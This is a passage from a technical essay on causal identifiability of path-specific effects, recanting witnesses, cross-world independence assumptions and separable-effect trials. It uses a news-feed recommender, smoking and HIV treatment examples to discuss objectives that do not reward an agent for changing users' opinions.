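- In model 1, every user is engaged by exactly one of the two feeds, so at least one of S(0) and S(1) is always 1. Every user clicks, and feed 1 scores 1.
- In model 2, neither feed engages the last third of users, and half of them don't click. Feed 1 scores 1 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

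Feed 0 scores 5/6 in both models, since a third of users are not engaged by it and half of those do not click.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual click rate with feed 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Actual click rate with feed 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Path-specific score of feed 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Path-specific score of feed 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

This difference between the models can change what the agent should do. Suppose running feed 1 carries a penalty of 0.1 clicks per user. In model 1 it scores 0.9 after the penalty, which beats feed 0 at about 0.83. In model 2 it scores about 0.73, so feed 0 is better. A designer with unlimited experimental data would know that feed 1 scores between 5/6 and 1 before the penalty, but not which feed is better under the objective.

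Cutting either branch after S gives the same result here. Avin and colleagues cut the direct arrow from S to Y, whereas this version cuts the branch through V. Because V equals S and the two play the same role in the click equation, either cut leaves one copy of S(0) and one copy of S(1) in that equation.

The trouble lies entirely in the unknown pairing of S(0) with S(1). With independent noise, the probability of a click in the altered model is

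Σ P(Y=1; S set to s, V set to v) · P(V=v; S set to s′) · P(S(1)=s, S(0)=s′)

where the sum runs over s, s′ and v. Experiments supply the first two factors. The last factor is a joint distribution of two potential outcomes under incompatible actions, and experiments supply only its margins, the distribution of S(1) and the distribution of S(0).

To extend the result to any graph with a recanting witness, Avin and colleagues first apply the two rules until no more changes are possible. They show that some recanting witness then has a cut arrow leaving it, and they restore every other cut arrow. Restoring arrows this way preserves identifiability, so if experiments could determine the original effect, they could also determine this simpler one. But the simpler effect reduces to the one in the four-variable graph above, where two models match on every experiment yet give different values for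 the effect. Experiments therefore can't determine the original effect either.

### Randomising what one mechanism receives

For Avin and colleagues, an experiment sets a variable to a value, and everything downstream responds to that value. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes experiments in which different downstream variables can respond to different values. In its example, a government audits a computer-vision system that issues speeding tickets. The auditors suspect that the system treats some car colours unfairly, but colour might also affect how other road users react and so how fast the car goes. They can edit the video so that a blue car appears red. The system then receives the colour red and the speed at which the blue car was driven, which is the combination that a natural direct effect requires.

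Such an experiment can reveal a natural direct effect even when hidden common causes of speed and tickets prevent ordinary experiments from doing so. It does not help with a recanting witness. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that a person or object can go through a given causal mechanism at most once, so a user's engagement can arise under feed 0 or feed 1, but not both. If the experimenter swaps the feeds next month, the user may have changed, so the second result may differ from what would have happened in the first month.

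They prove that such experiments can sample a counterfactual directly only if it never requires two conflicting versions of the same mechanism. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates this condition. In the feed example, the path-specific score requires the engagement mechanism to run once with feed 0 and once with feed 1 for the same user.

The score also cannot be computed indirectly from other data that these stronger experiments produce, unless the investigator makes assumptions beyond the causal graph. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that, without such assumptions, no counterfactual outside the class that can be sampled is identifiable from data inside it. In Models 1 and 2, for example, an experimenter could pass one engagement value to the opinion mechanism and another to the click mechanism, but would still observe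 only one of S(0) and S(1) for each user, and the two models would still produce the same data.

### Agents that act over time

The feed example has the same shape as any problem in which an agent's influence lasts for more than one step. In the model used by Farquhar and colleagues, the action A₀ affects the next robust state S₁, which the agent may freely influence. S₁ affects later reward directly, and it also affects the later delicate state Z₂, which affects reward in turn. The objective permits the direct route and cuts the arrow into Z₂:

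```
permitted:  A₀ ──► S₁ ──► reward
forbidden:  A₀ ──► S₁ ──► Z₂ ──► reward
```

S₁ is therefore a recanting witness. For a recommender, S₁ might record which users come back next month. The designer wants to count the extra clicks from their return, but not clicks caused by any change in their preferences. To score a feed that brings a user back, the trainer would have to know what preferences that user would have developed under the default feed, when they might have stayed away.

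An objective that looks only one step ahead avoids this. The action affects S₁ and Z₁, both affect the reward, and the episode ends before S₁ can influence the delicate state. The only cut is on the arrow from A₀ to Z₁, which leaves the action, so there is no recanting witness. With independent noise, the expected reward of action a relative to the default ā is

Σ E(R | a, s, z) · P(S₁=s | a) · P(Z₁=z | ā)

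where the sum runs over s and z, and everything is conditional on the state in which the agent acts. Experiments can supply each factor.

Farquhar and colleagues correctly conclude that S₁ is the problem for their own objectives and that one-step effects are the exception. But they reverse the condition when they restate the 2005 theorem, saying that an effect is not identifiable if and only if there is no variable with the properties of a recanting witness. Correctly stated, an effect in a graph without hidden common causes is not identifiable if and only if there is such a variable.

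Their version also requires only some path from the action to the variable, whereas the criterion requires a path without cuts. The difference matters because cutting A₀ → S₁ would give S₁ its default value on both routes, which would remove the conflict.

A designer could use that fact to get an identifiable objective, but each option has a drawback. Cutting A₀ → S₁ gives the agent no credit for bringing users back. Leaving S₁ → Z₂ uncut rewards it for changing preferences by bringing users back. Looking only one step ahead makes it ignore all later rewards. The feed example offers even less choice. Only one arrow leaves the feed, so the only objectives that experiments can determine there count either all of the feed's influence on clicks or none of it.

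The same obstacle appears when several agents act in turn. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider an AI system that suggests treatments for patients with sepsis and a clinician who may override it. They measure how much of a suggestion's effect passes through the clinician's responses by combining the actions the clinician would take after one suggestion with the actions the AI would take after another. Using the recanting witness criterion, they prove that this effect is not identifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the suggestion, and they add that experimental data would not change the result.

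### Assumptions that supply the missing pairing

All these negative results leave the form of the equations open. Avin and colleagues note that in linear models path-specific effects are identifiable even with a recanting witness. If

S = αA + U_S, V = βS + U_V, Y = γS + δV + U_Y

then switching the feed changes S by exactly α for every user, so S(0) fixes S(1). Cutting the branch through V leaves an effect of αγ, and experiments can measure both coefficients.

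This calculation also works without full linearity if expected clicks are the sum of one term that depends on engagement and another that depends on opinion. The trainer can then average the two terms separately, without knowing which values of S(0) and S(1) occur together. The pairing matters in the feed example because engagement and opinion interact. A changed opinion produces extra clicks only among users who are not engaged.

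*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) gives an algorithm that determines, for any counterfactual and any causal graph, whether experiments are enough to answer the counterfactual question. Shpitser and Pearl also respond to the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. They reply that every counterfactual question has an answer in a linear model, so such a question cannot be nonsense in itself, and that whether data can answer it depends on what else we know.

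A different assumption, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call noise monotonicity, is that the possible values of each variable have an order, and that a higher value of the random noise never moves the variable down that order, whatever values its causes take. In the feed example, this means that we can rank users by how easily they become engaged, and that the ranking is the same for both feeds. Feed 0 fails to engage the lowest third and feed 1 fails to engage the lowest two thirds, so neither feed engages the lowest third. This is model 2, in which feed 1 scores 5/6.

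This assumption makes the effect identifiable, but data cannot show that it is true. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any decision process of the kind they study, and any chosen order of each variable's values, some model satisfies noise monotonicity and fits the observed distribution exactly. The chosen order can change the estimated effect when a variable has more than two values. In their test, six simulated agents moved up, down or straight on through a network. Assuming the wrong order of moves could produce large errors in the estimates, although the exact reverse of the right order added comparatively little error.

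A simulator also supplies the missing pairing, because a programmer can run the same simulated user with both feeds and the same random numbers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe their objectives as identifiable in simulation, but the answer depends on how the programmer wrote the simulator.

Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each user. It could count the user as engaged by feed 0 if the number is above 1/3 and by feed 1 if it is above 2/3, which reproduces model 2. Or it could keep the rule for feed 0 and count the user as engaged by feed 1 if the number is below 1/3, which reproduces model 1. Both programs would match every experiment on real users. But if showing feed 1 reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, an agent trained on the model 1 program would choose feed 1, while an agent trained on the model 2 program would choose feed 0.

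## Hidden common causes and assumptions that cannot be tested

An objective that looks only one step ahead has no recanting witness, but the formula for computing it requires the noise terms to be independent. The natural direct effect of 8 clicks in the feed example depends on the same condition. Independence can fail when an unmeasured trait of the users affects two of the variables in the graph. It can also fail in a way that no experiment on those variables would reveal.

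### Deriving the mediation formula

Pearl calls the formula behind the figure of 8 clicks the mediation formula. To see what it assumes, suppose a designer assigns the two feeds at random. The unknown quantity is E[Y(1, M(0))], the average clicks of users who have the tailored feed but keep the opinions they would have had with the plain one. The derivation has five lines:

```
E[Y(1, M(0))]
 1.  = Σₘ E[Y(1,m) | M(0)=m] · P(M(0)=m)            averaging over groups
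 2.  = Σₘ E[Y(1,m)] · P(M(0)=m)                     CROSS-WORLD INDEPENDENCE
 3.  = Σₘ E[Y(1,m) | A=1] · P(M(0)=m | A=0)         random assignment
 4.  = Σₘ E[Y(1,m) | A=1, M(1)=m] · P(M(0)=m | A=0) independence in one world
 5.  = Σₘ E[Y | A=1, M=m] · P(M=m | A=0)            observed values
```

Subtracting E[Y | A=0], the average with the plain feed, gives the natural direct effect.

Line 1 groups users by the opinion they would hold with the plain feed. Line 3 holds because users were assigned to feeds at random. Line 4 means that users who come to hold opinion m with the tailored feed click as often as all users would if they were given that feed and that opinion. An experiment that also set people's opinions could test this. Line 5 replaces potential outcomes with the values the designer observes.

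Line 2 needs cross-world independence, the assumption that potential outcomes under incompatible actions are statistically independent. Here it means that a user's opinion with the plain feed, M(0), doesn't help predict how often the same user would click with the tailored feed and a given opinion m, Y(1, m). Testing this would require observing both for the same person, but a user can't forget a month of articles from one feed before trying the other.

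Line 2 can fail, as it does in the variant of the feed example from the first section in which the users who are always hard-line click most. With the tailored feed, hard-line users average 40 clicks whether we look at the sixty who hold that opinion or set all hundred to hold it, so line 4 holds. But the average is 60 among the twenty who are hard-line even with the plain feed. Line 1 therefore gives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 24, while line 2 gives 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20. As a result, the mediation formula gives a natural direct effect of 8 when the true value is 12.

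Researchers rely on this step more often than they may realise. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* cites a finding that about 60 per cent of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained at least one mediation test. Shpitser advises researchers to defend the assumption with strong knowledge of the subject, calculate how much the answer would change if the assumption were false, or replace the question with one that an experiment can answer.

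### Two models with the same experimental predictions

Whether line 2 is legitimate depends on what we take a causal graph to mean. In the independent-errors model (NPSEM-IE in the literature), all the noise terms are independent of one another. In the single-world model (FFRCISTG), independence need hold only among potential outcomes that could occur together in one hypothetical world. For the graph of feed, opinion and clicks, with feeds assigned at random, the two models make these claims:

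| Independent quantities | Single-world model | Independent-errors model |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, m) and M(0) | Yes | Yes |
| Y(1, m) and M(1) | Yes | Yes |
| Y(1, m) and M(0) | No claim | Yes |
| Y(0, m) and M(1) | No claim | Yes |

An experiment on these three variables puts each user in one world, with one feed, so it cannot distinguish the independent-errors model from the single-world model, even if it sets opinions. The natural direct effect is identifiable in the independent-errors model but not in the single-world model, even in the simplest graph, which has no recanting witness.

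Robins and Richardson also describe an "agnostic" model, which predicts the results of interventions without assuming that potential outcomes exist. The natural direct effect is not defined in that model. So three researchers could agree on the graph and every experimental result, yet one would say the effect is 8, another that it exists but the data do not determine it, and a third that the question has no meaning as it stands.

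The speed-camera experiment in the previous section does not contradict this. The auditors could change the colour that the software received without changing the colour of the car, which amounts to adding a variable to the graph.

### A common cause that appears in no single world

The extra claims of the independent-errors model would matter little if they failed only in contrived numerical examples. Robins wrote in 2003 that it is hard to construct realistic cases where the single-world model holds but the independent-errors model fails. Robins and Richardson later offered a medical example and left readers to judge whether it was realistic. In it, the action is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack.

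Suppose the body produces a substance U that lowers blood pressure by binding to receptors in a neck artery. U also damages the heart's arteries, but only with the help of a protein that appears there when a person inhales tar or other chemicals in smoke. Nicotine permanently occupies all of those neck receptors.

In people who do not smoke, U affects blood pressure but cannot damage the heart, because the protein is missing. In smokers, U damages the heart but cannot affect blood pressure, because nicotine occupies the receptors. So U is not a common cause of blood pressure and heart attacks in either group. A trial that assigned smoking at random and also set blood pressure would produce exactly the results that the simple three-variable graph predicts.

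The natural direct effect instead depends on how many heart attacks people would have if they smoked but kept the blood pressure they would have as non-smokers. U affects both that blood pressure and the risk of a heart attack when smoking. People who produce a lot of U would have low blood pressure as non-smokers, and smoking would harm their hearts most. The mediation formula assigns people with low blood pressure the average risk among smokers with that pressure, which is too low for them, and it overstates the risk for people with high blood pressure.

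The choice of default action also matters here. If smoking is the default and we ask what would happen to non-smokers with a smoker's blood pressure, U affects neither quantity, and the corresponding formula is correct in this scenario. A researcher could not tell from trial data on smoking, blood pressure and heart attacks that one formula works and the other fails, and would need to know about the receptors and the protein.

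### Recanting districts

If we know about a hidden common cause, we can put it in the graph and ask which path-specific effects can still be identified. Shpitser answers this with districts. In the graph, a double-headed arrow joins any two variables that share an unmeasured cause. A district is a set of variables connected by chains of these arrows, and a variable with no such arrows is a district by itself. Districts exclude the action and any variable that doesn't affect the outcome except through the action.

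A district is recanting if a permitted path and a forbidden path both begin with a step from the action into that district. The two paths may enter at different variables. If they enter at the same variable and separate later, there is a recanting witness, so the new test covers the old one.

Districts matter because hidden causes make their members vary together, and an experiment must therefore measure them together. Shpitser's formula for the outcome multiplies one factor for each district and sums over the values of the intermediate variables:

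Σ ∏ P(variables in the district; their causes outside it set to given values)

When the action is one of those outside causes, it takes its new value for districts entered by permitted arrows and its default value for districts entered by forbidden arrows. Each factor is then the result of an experiment. The factor for a recanting district would require both values of the action for variables whose joint behaviour matters, and no experiment can set the action to both values at once.

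Shpitser proves that experiments determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting district. If there is one, two models can share the graph and agree in every experiment but give different values for the effect. Without a recanting district, observational data determine the path-specific effect whenever they determine the total effect. The analyst then substitutes the default action into the formula for the total effect for every district that the forbidden arrows enter.

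Both halves of the theorem assume a structural causal model whose noise terms are independent once all the hidden causes are in the graph. Passing the test therefore shows only that the hidden causes drawn in the graph introduce no further problems, and cross-world independence is still needed.

An effect along a chosen pathway can sometimes be estimated despite a hidden common cause. Shpitser's main example is a course of HIV drugs taken over two months. The drugs can be toxic, and toxicity can lead patients to skip doses. Both affect survival. The patient's unmeasured general health affects toxicity and survival. An investigator wants to estimate the drugs' effect on survival through adherence, with toxicity held at what it would have been under the default treatment.

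The hidden health variable places survival and both months' toxicity in one district. Each month's adherence is its own district. All arrows from the drugs into the large district are forbidden, and all those into the adherence districts are permitted, so the effect is identifiable.

Either of two small changes to the graph would make the effect of the whole course of treatment impossible to determine, even though the resulting conflict concerns only one month's treatment. If something unmeasured affects both toxicity and adherence in the second month, the two belong to the same district, and the drugs then have both a permitted and a forbidden arrow into it. If skipping doses in the first month changes toxicity in the second, first-month adherence becomes a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly and through toxicity.

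### An unmeasured trait in the recommender

The one-step recommender fails in the same way if an unmeasured trait affects both engagement and opinion:

```
permitted:  A (feed) ──► S (engagement) ──► Y (clicks)
forbidden:  A (feed) ──► M (opinion) ─────► Y (clicks)
hidden:     S ◄──► M   (an unmeasured trait affects both)
```

There is no recanting witness, because the permitted and forbidden routes separate at the feed. But engagement and opinion share a hidden common cause, so they form a district, and the feed has a permitted arrow into one and a forbidden arrow into the other.

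Suppose half the users are combative by temperament, which the designer cannot observe. With the plain feed, nobody is engaged, and only the combative users are hard-line, while the rest are moderate. With the tailored feed, everybody is hard-line and half the users are engaged. Users who are both engaged and hard-line click 40 times a month, and all others click 10 times. The tailored feed engages the combative users in model 1 and the other users in model 2.

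| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average clicks with the plain feed | 10 | 10 |
| Average clicks with the tailored feed | 25 | 25 |
| Path-specific score of the tailored feed | 25 | 10 |

The path-specific score combines the engagement each user would have under the tailored feed with the opinion they would have under the plain one. In model 1, combative users are then both engaged and hard-line, and they click 40 times. In model 2, the engaged users are moderate and the hard-line users are not engaged, so everybody clicks 10 times. Under the objective, the tailored feed gets credit for all 15 extra clicks in model 1 and none in model 2. The one-step formula from the previous section, which ignores the trait, gives a score of 17.5 and an effect of 7.5 clicks, which are wrong in both models.

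Random assignment does not help, because it makes the users with each feed alike on average, but the score depends on which of the engaged users would have been hard-line with the other feed. Experiments that set engagement or opinion also give the same results in both models. The designer would not find a correlation between engagement and opinion either, because with each feed one of the two is the same for everybody. The trait, like the substance U, only connects engagement with one feed to opinion with the other.

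Measuring the trait solves the problem. Robins and Richardson show that, in the independent-errors model, the natural direct effect is still identifiable if the common cause is measured and the action does not affect it. The trainer applies the formula separately to combative users and to the rest, then averages the results, which gives 25 in model 1 and 10 in model 2. A trainer who cannot measure the trait can only bound the effect or use proxies for the trait.

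Measuring users' temperament is not enough if the feed can change it. If the feed makes people more combative, and this changes both their engagement and their opinions, temperament becomes a recanting witness. A designer would therefore want to record temperament before users see any feed, and to have some reason to think it remains stable afterward.

### Effects for particular groups of users

A recommender usually chooses each user's feed using what it knows about that user. The trainer then needs the path-specific effect among users with the same recorded features, which can be harder to obtain than the average effect over all users. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives an example in which the average effect is identifiable but the effect within a group is not.

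Suppose some users subscribe to a political newsletter either because they are combative or because they have a lot of free time. Being combative also affects their opinions, and free time affects how much they click. The two traits are unrelated in the population, so opinion and clicks share no hidden cause and the average effect is identifiable. But the traits are related among subscribers, because a subscriber with little free time is probably combative.

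Statisticians call this "explaining away". Shpitser illustrates it with a hallway light that comes on if anybody flips a switch at either end. Alice sees the light come on, knows she did not touch her switch, and concludes that Uma flipped the other one. The switches are independent until we know the light is on. Likewise, looking only at subscribers creates a dependence between opinion and clicks that makes the effect in that group impossible to determine.

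Malinsky and colleagues provide an algorithm for such cases:

1. Go through the features that define the group. Wherever the graph shows that observing a feature and setting it by intervention would give the same answer, treat it as set.
2. Try to identify the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining features, using the existing method for path-specific effects.
3. Divide by the distribution of the remaining features to get the distribution within the group.

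The algorithm is complete, meaning that if it fails, the available data do not determine the effect in that group under the assumed graph. Recording more about each user can therefore help or hurt. Recording temperament would make the score in the previous example computable, while tailoring the objective to newsletter subscribers could make a computable score impossible to compute.

### The dispute over untestable assumptions

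These theorems don't establish whether anyone should assume cross-world independence. Critics in the tradition of Karl Popper, among whom Robins and Richardson count Dawid, argue that a theory is not scientific if no experiment could refute its predictions. By that standard, the claim that the natural direct effect in the feed example equals 8 is not scientific. An old slogan in statistics, "no causation without manipulation", expresses the same attitude, and Pearl's reply is "causation before manipulation".

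Pearl's position has a reasonable philosophical defence. If potential outcomes of different variables depend on each other, one can argue that they must have a common cause, which belongs in the graph. On this view, the smoking example shows only that the graph omits U. With U included, blood pressure and heart attacks form a recanting district, and the theory correctly implies that the effect is not identifiable. The defence is weak in practice because no trial of smoking and blood pressure would give anyone a reason to add U.

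In a May 2010 blog exchange, *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations*, Richardson, Robins and Pearl (2010) disagreed first about what gives a counterfactual its meaning. Robins and Richardson wrote that all counterfactuals are somewhat vague, and that we make them precise by describing the intervention we have in mind, even a purely hypothetical one. Pearl answered that the laws of physics define counterfactuals before anybody contemplates an intervention. Newton, for example, concluded that the moon causes the tides without thinking about how to move the moon. On Pearl's view, such knowledge is useful because it isn't tied to one manipulation, and people who later plan an intervention have to work out how it fits.

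Richardson thought this missed the point. In a comment the next day, he wrote that Pearl's example would work against an opponent who rejected counterfactuals, but that he and Robins accepted them. They objected to assumptions that are "intrinsically untestable, yet lead to identification claims". He doubted that epidemiologists or social scientists often know enough to justify such an assumption, since even matching what a randomised experiment would have shown is difficult. He pointed out that someone who assumes independent errors claims to know more than colleagues who could run experiments on the same variables.

 

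Richardson's point is hard to dispute when applied to people's opinions. Newton knew far more about gravity than a designer knows about what links a user's opinion under one feed to the same user's clicks under another.

Robins and Richardson themselves acknowledge, though, that the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than the Popperian critics suggest. Many experiments that could in principle test a causal claim are unethical or impractical. When researchers do run an experiment, they must assume that the participants resemble everybody else and that the intervention changed only what it was supposed to change. An experiment that "set" users' political opinions would be open to doubt on all these counts.

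However, a researcher who accepts one untestable independence assumption needs a reason not to accept others. Robins and Richardson point out that the natural direct effect would be identifiable even with a recanting witness if one further assumed that a variable's values under the two actions are independent of each other. In the two-model example of the previous section, this would mean that 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of users are engaged by neither feed, so feed 1 would score 8/9, compared with 5/6 under noise monotonicity for the same data. They see no empirical basis for choosing between assumptions of this kind and advise against adopting them just to get an answer.

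A defender of independent errors can reply that separate mechanisms may well have unrelated noise, whereas S(0) and S(1) come from the same mechanism in the same person, so there is little reason to expect them to be independent. This distinction is fair, but it rests on a judgement about mechanisms rather than on data.

Pearl also answered the charge of untestability by describing a real experiment that would measure a natural direct effect, in which smokers are given cigarettes without nicotine. If nicotine acts on the heart only by raising blood pressure, and nothing else in the smoke affects blood pressure, these smokers would have the blood pressure of non-smokers. Robins and Richardson accept the example but argue that it works by splitting smoking into two treatments, nicotine and everything else, that were not in the original graph.

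## Splitting the action so that each route can be switched separately

Robins and Richardson turned the nicotine-free cigarette example into a general method. The investigator replaces the action with components that each drive one route, then works out what would happen if the components had different settings. Statisticians call effects defined this way separable effects.

### Nicotine and everything else

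Suppose a trial assigns some people to keep smoking (A = 1) and others to quit (A = 0). The expanded graph adds two variables, N for exposure to nicotine and O for exposure to everything else in the smoke:

```
A ──► N (nicotine) ─────────► M (blood pressure) ──► Y (heart attack)
│                                                    ▲
└───► O (everything else) ───────────────────────────┘
```

In this trial, smokers get both components and quitters get neither, so N = O = A. Leaving arrows out of the graph amounts to assuming that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure and that the rest of the smoke does not affect blood pressure.

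The quantity of interest is now E[Y(n=0, o=1)], the rate of heart attacks if all smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Each component is set to one value, so Y(n=0, o=1) is an ordinary potential outcome, not a nested one. But if the graph is right, smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would have blood pressure M(0), so Y(n=0, o=1) equals the nested quantity Y(1, M(0)) for every person.

Nobody in the trial had this combination, and normally that would mean the data cannot determine the result. Robins and Richardson show that here they can:

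```
P(Y=y, M=m; N set to 0, O set to 1)
 1.  = P(y | O=1, m) · P(m | N=0)             the expanded graph
 2.  = P(y | O=1, N=1, m) · P(m | N=0, O=0)   the two missing arrows
 3.  = P(y | A=1, m) · P(m | A=0)             N = O = A in the data
```

Averaging Y over this distribution and subtracting the rate among quitters gives the mediation formula again. This time the derivation doesn't use cross-world independence, and it holds in the single-world model and even in the agnostic one.

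The investigator still has to assume that the two components act as drawn and that blood pressure and heart attacks have no hidden common cause in the expanded graph. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes could refute these assumptions. It would reveal the imaginary substance U from the previous section, which no trial of smoking and blood pressure could do. People who smoke without nicotine have free receptors in the neck and the harmful protein in the heart, so U would affect both their blood pressure and their hearts.

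### A four-arm trial for the recommender

Suppose the tailored feed differs from the plain one in two ways. It picks articles to suit the user, and it adds a persuasive comment above each article. A designer could build the agent with two output channels, one for content and one for persuasion, and switch them independently. Existing data cover only two of the four combinations, but if the content channel does not affect opinions and the comments affect clicks only through opinions, the numbers in the feed example predict the other two:

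| Articles | Persuasive comments | Average clicks | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Off | 12 | Existing data |
| Tailored | On | 30 | Existing data |
| Tailored | Off | 20 | Predicted |
| Plain | On | 16 | Predicted |

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, in which Robins, Richardson and Shpitser extend the method, gives two conditions that are sufficient for such a prediction. For the interventionist approach to yield the figure of 20, they amount to this:

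1. With the comments off, the distribution of opinions is the same for tailored articles as for plain ones.
2. Among users who have tailored articles and hold the same opinion, the distribution of clicks is the same with the comments on or off.

Both conditions compare groups in a trial, and neither requires anyone to set a user's opinion. This is an advantage when it is unclear what setting the variable would involve, as with political opinions.

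The trial can also distinguish two cases that earlier experiments could not. In the variant of the feed example where users who are always hard-line click the most, the arm with tailored articles and no comments would average 24 clicks instead of 20. The second condition would visibly fail, because hard-line users with tailored articles would average 40 clicks with the comments on and 60 with them off.

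If the result is not 20, the designer cannot tell from it which assumption was wrong. The comments might attract clicks directly, or some trait might link users' opinions to their clicking. Even a result of exactly 20 would not prove that the comments have no direct effect on anyone, since effects on different users can cancel. The designer should also run the original two feeds alongside the four new arms. If switching both channels on does not reproduce the tailored feed's results, then that feed has some other active component, such as its layout.

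The components have to be things that somebody can actually switch. An analyst could always define two variables as copies of A and draw the expanded graph with them. The existing data would fit that graph trivially, but nobody could run the trial. Finding one real component is enough. If the designer can turn off the comments, the rest of the feed can serve as the other.

Sometimes the question can be answered only by adding a new arm. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* illustrates this with two hypothetical studies of river blindness. People inside a trial are randomly given the drug ivermectin or a placebo, while people outside it can buy the drug from local shops. Ivermectin sometimes provokes an immune reaction that damages eyesight, and a clinic treats this reaction only in trial participants. Some people are more inclined than others to take whatever medicine is available.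 This inclination affects who takes ivermectin outside the trial and which trial participants accept treatment at the clinic.

The natural direct effect of being in the trial is the benefit of having the clinic if people decide about ivermectin as they would outside the trial. The mediation formula generally gives the wrong value for this effect, because the inclination links ivermectin use in one setting to eyesight in the other. Researchers could measure the effect directly by opening the clinic to people outside the trial, as long as those people decided about ivermectin before they heard about the clinic.

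### Closing a route and disregarding it

Pearl had described policies of this kind in 2001. A law that bars employers from asking about applicants' gender closes the direct route from gender to hiring, and the natural indirect effect predicts the difference in hiring between genders that will remain through qualifications. Pearl adds that this works only if the employer has no other indication of gender. Similarly, a firm can conceal a decision from a competitor, or bluff by announcing a decision and secretly telling its staff to ignore it.

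Pearl recognised that adding variables to the model could represent such policies, but he considered this unnatural and saw natural effects as a way to avoid it. Robins and Richardson recommend looking for the extra variables, because the search can lead an investigator to a practical experiment or show that the required intervention would be "quite a stretch". Their advice seems better for a designer, since somebody has to build the separate channels before anyone can close one.

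Closing a route has different results from training an agent on a path-specific objective. For the tailored feed, with 100 users:

| | Clicks credited per user | Actual clicks per user | Hard-line users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded for all clicks | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Path-specific objective, comments on | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Comments removed, agent rewarded for all clicks | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Removing the comments is the only change that prevents the conversions. It also makes the reward observable, because users' clicks then reflect the opinions they would have had under the plain feed. The trainer can therefore count real clicks instead of estimating hypothetical ones.

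This protection depends on the articles themselves having no effect on opinions. The four-arm trial can check that only for the articles it includes, but an agent rewarded for clicks will go on to try others. If the inflammatory feed from the earlier example works entirely through its choice of articles, such an agent would still choose it, whereas the path-specific objective would still favour the tailored feed.

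So a designer may want both measures. Removing the comments prevents harm through a channel the designer knows about, including harm the agent has no incentive to cause. The path-specific objective removes the reward for finding another way to change opinions, though the designer must again fill in the opinions users would have held.

### When the routes separate too late

The method extends to any number of arrows leaving the action. The edge-expanded graph gives each of these arrows its own component. In the smoking example, N and O are the components for A → M and A → Y. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* proves that if there is no recanting witness, every person's path-specific outcome equals their outcome under an ordinary intervention on these components. When many arrows leave the action, the action is unlikely to have a real component for each one.

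If a permitted and a forbidden route separate only after a shared intermediate variable, splitting the action does not separate them. Take the earlier case in which the feed also affects reading time, which affects both opinions and clicks. The designer wants to count clicks that come from longer reading, but not those that come from opinions changed by longer reading. The trial arm with tailored articles and no comments then measures different things depending on which component affects reading time:

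| What affects reading time | Routes that the trial arm counts | Can existing data predict the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments only | Feed → clicks | Yes |
| Articles only | Feed → clicks; feed → reading → clicks; feed → reading → opinion → clicks | Yes |
| Both | No set of routes from the original feed | No |

The answers in the last column assume no hidden common causes. The designer wanted a measure that combines the reading time produced by the tailored feed with opinions formed at the plain feed's reading time, and the trial arm does not provide it in any of the three cases. For example, when only the articles affect reading time, users who read longer still change their minds, and the resulting clicks count.

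In the third case, the user's reading time with the mixed feed may differ from their reading time with either original feed. In the earlier example with two indistinguishable models, where feed 1 scores either 1 or 5/6, suppose the designer mixes components of the two feeds and the mixture engages half the users. All of those users click, and so do half of the others, which gives a click rate of 3/4. A trial would measure this rate accurately, but the designer could not tell from it which of the two scores is right.

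The interventional and nested counterfactual questions therefore have different answers here. The interventional question is about the clicks users would make if the designer built a feed without the comments, while the nested counterfactual question is about the clicks each user would make with the opinion he or she would have held under the plain feed. The two answers are the same if the action is split into suitable components and there is no recanting witness. If there is one, a designer can still run the trial and may find its result more useful, but should not report it as the path-specific effect.

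### Changing what one mechanism receives

The speed-camera audit described earlier uses a similar technique, which Raghavan and Bareinboim call counterfactual randomisation. Only chosen mechanisms receive the new value, while the others still receive the natural one. The auditors can do this because the pixels in the video carry all the information about the car's colour that reaches the ticketing software. Like nicotine in the cigarette example, the pixels are a separate carrier for one route.

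The experimenter can intervene in this way only where an arrow leaves the variable. Raghavan and Bareinboim point out in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* that an experimenter cannot bypass a variable's direct effects to change what a later descendant receives from it. For instance, if the feed affects clicks only through engagement, the experimenter cannot give the clicking mechanism one feed and the opinion mechanism another.

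Raghavan and Bareinboim give a procedure for deciding whether an experiment can sample a given counterfactual, and they prove that it succeeds whenever sampling is possible. The procedure goes through the variables in causal order and lists the inputs that each mechanism would need. It fails if these inputs conflict or if the experimenter cannot supply one of them.

They apply this to a college that uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for scholarships. The college wants any applicant who is admitted but refused a scholarship to be someone who would also have been refused it if they were of a different race. Hidden biases shared by the two models prevent ordinary experiments from measuring violations of this rule. But if race is visible only through the applicant's name, the college can send the same application to the two models under different names.

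In 1,000 simulations, nearly half of the classifiers trained with fairness measures from ordinary experiments violated the rule by more than five percentage points, while those trained directly on the counterfactual measure nearly always satisfied it. The condition about names is hard to meet because an address or a school may also indicate race. Pearl attached the same condition to the ban on asking about gender.

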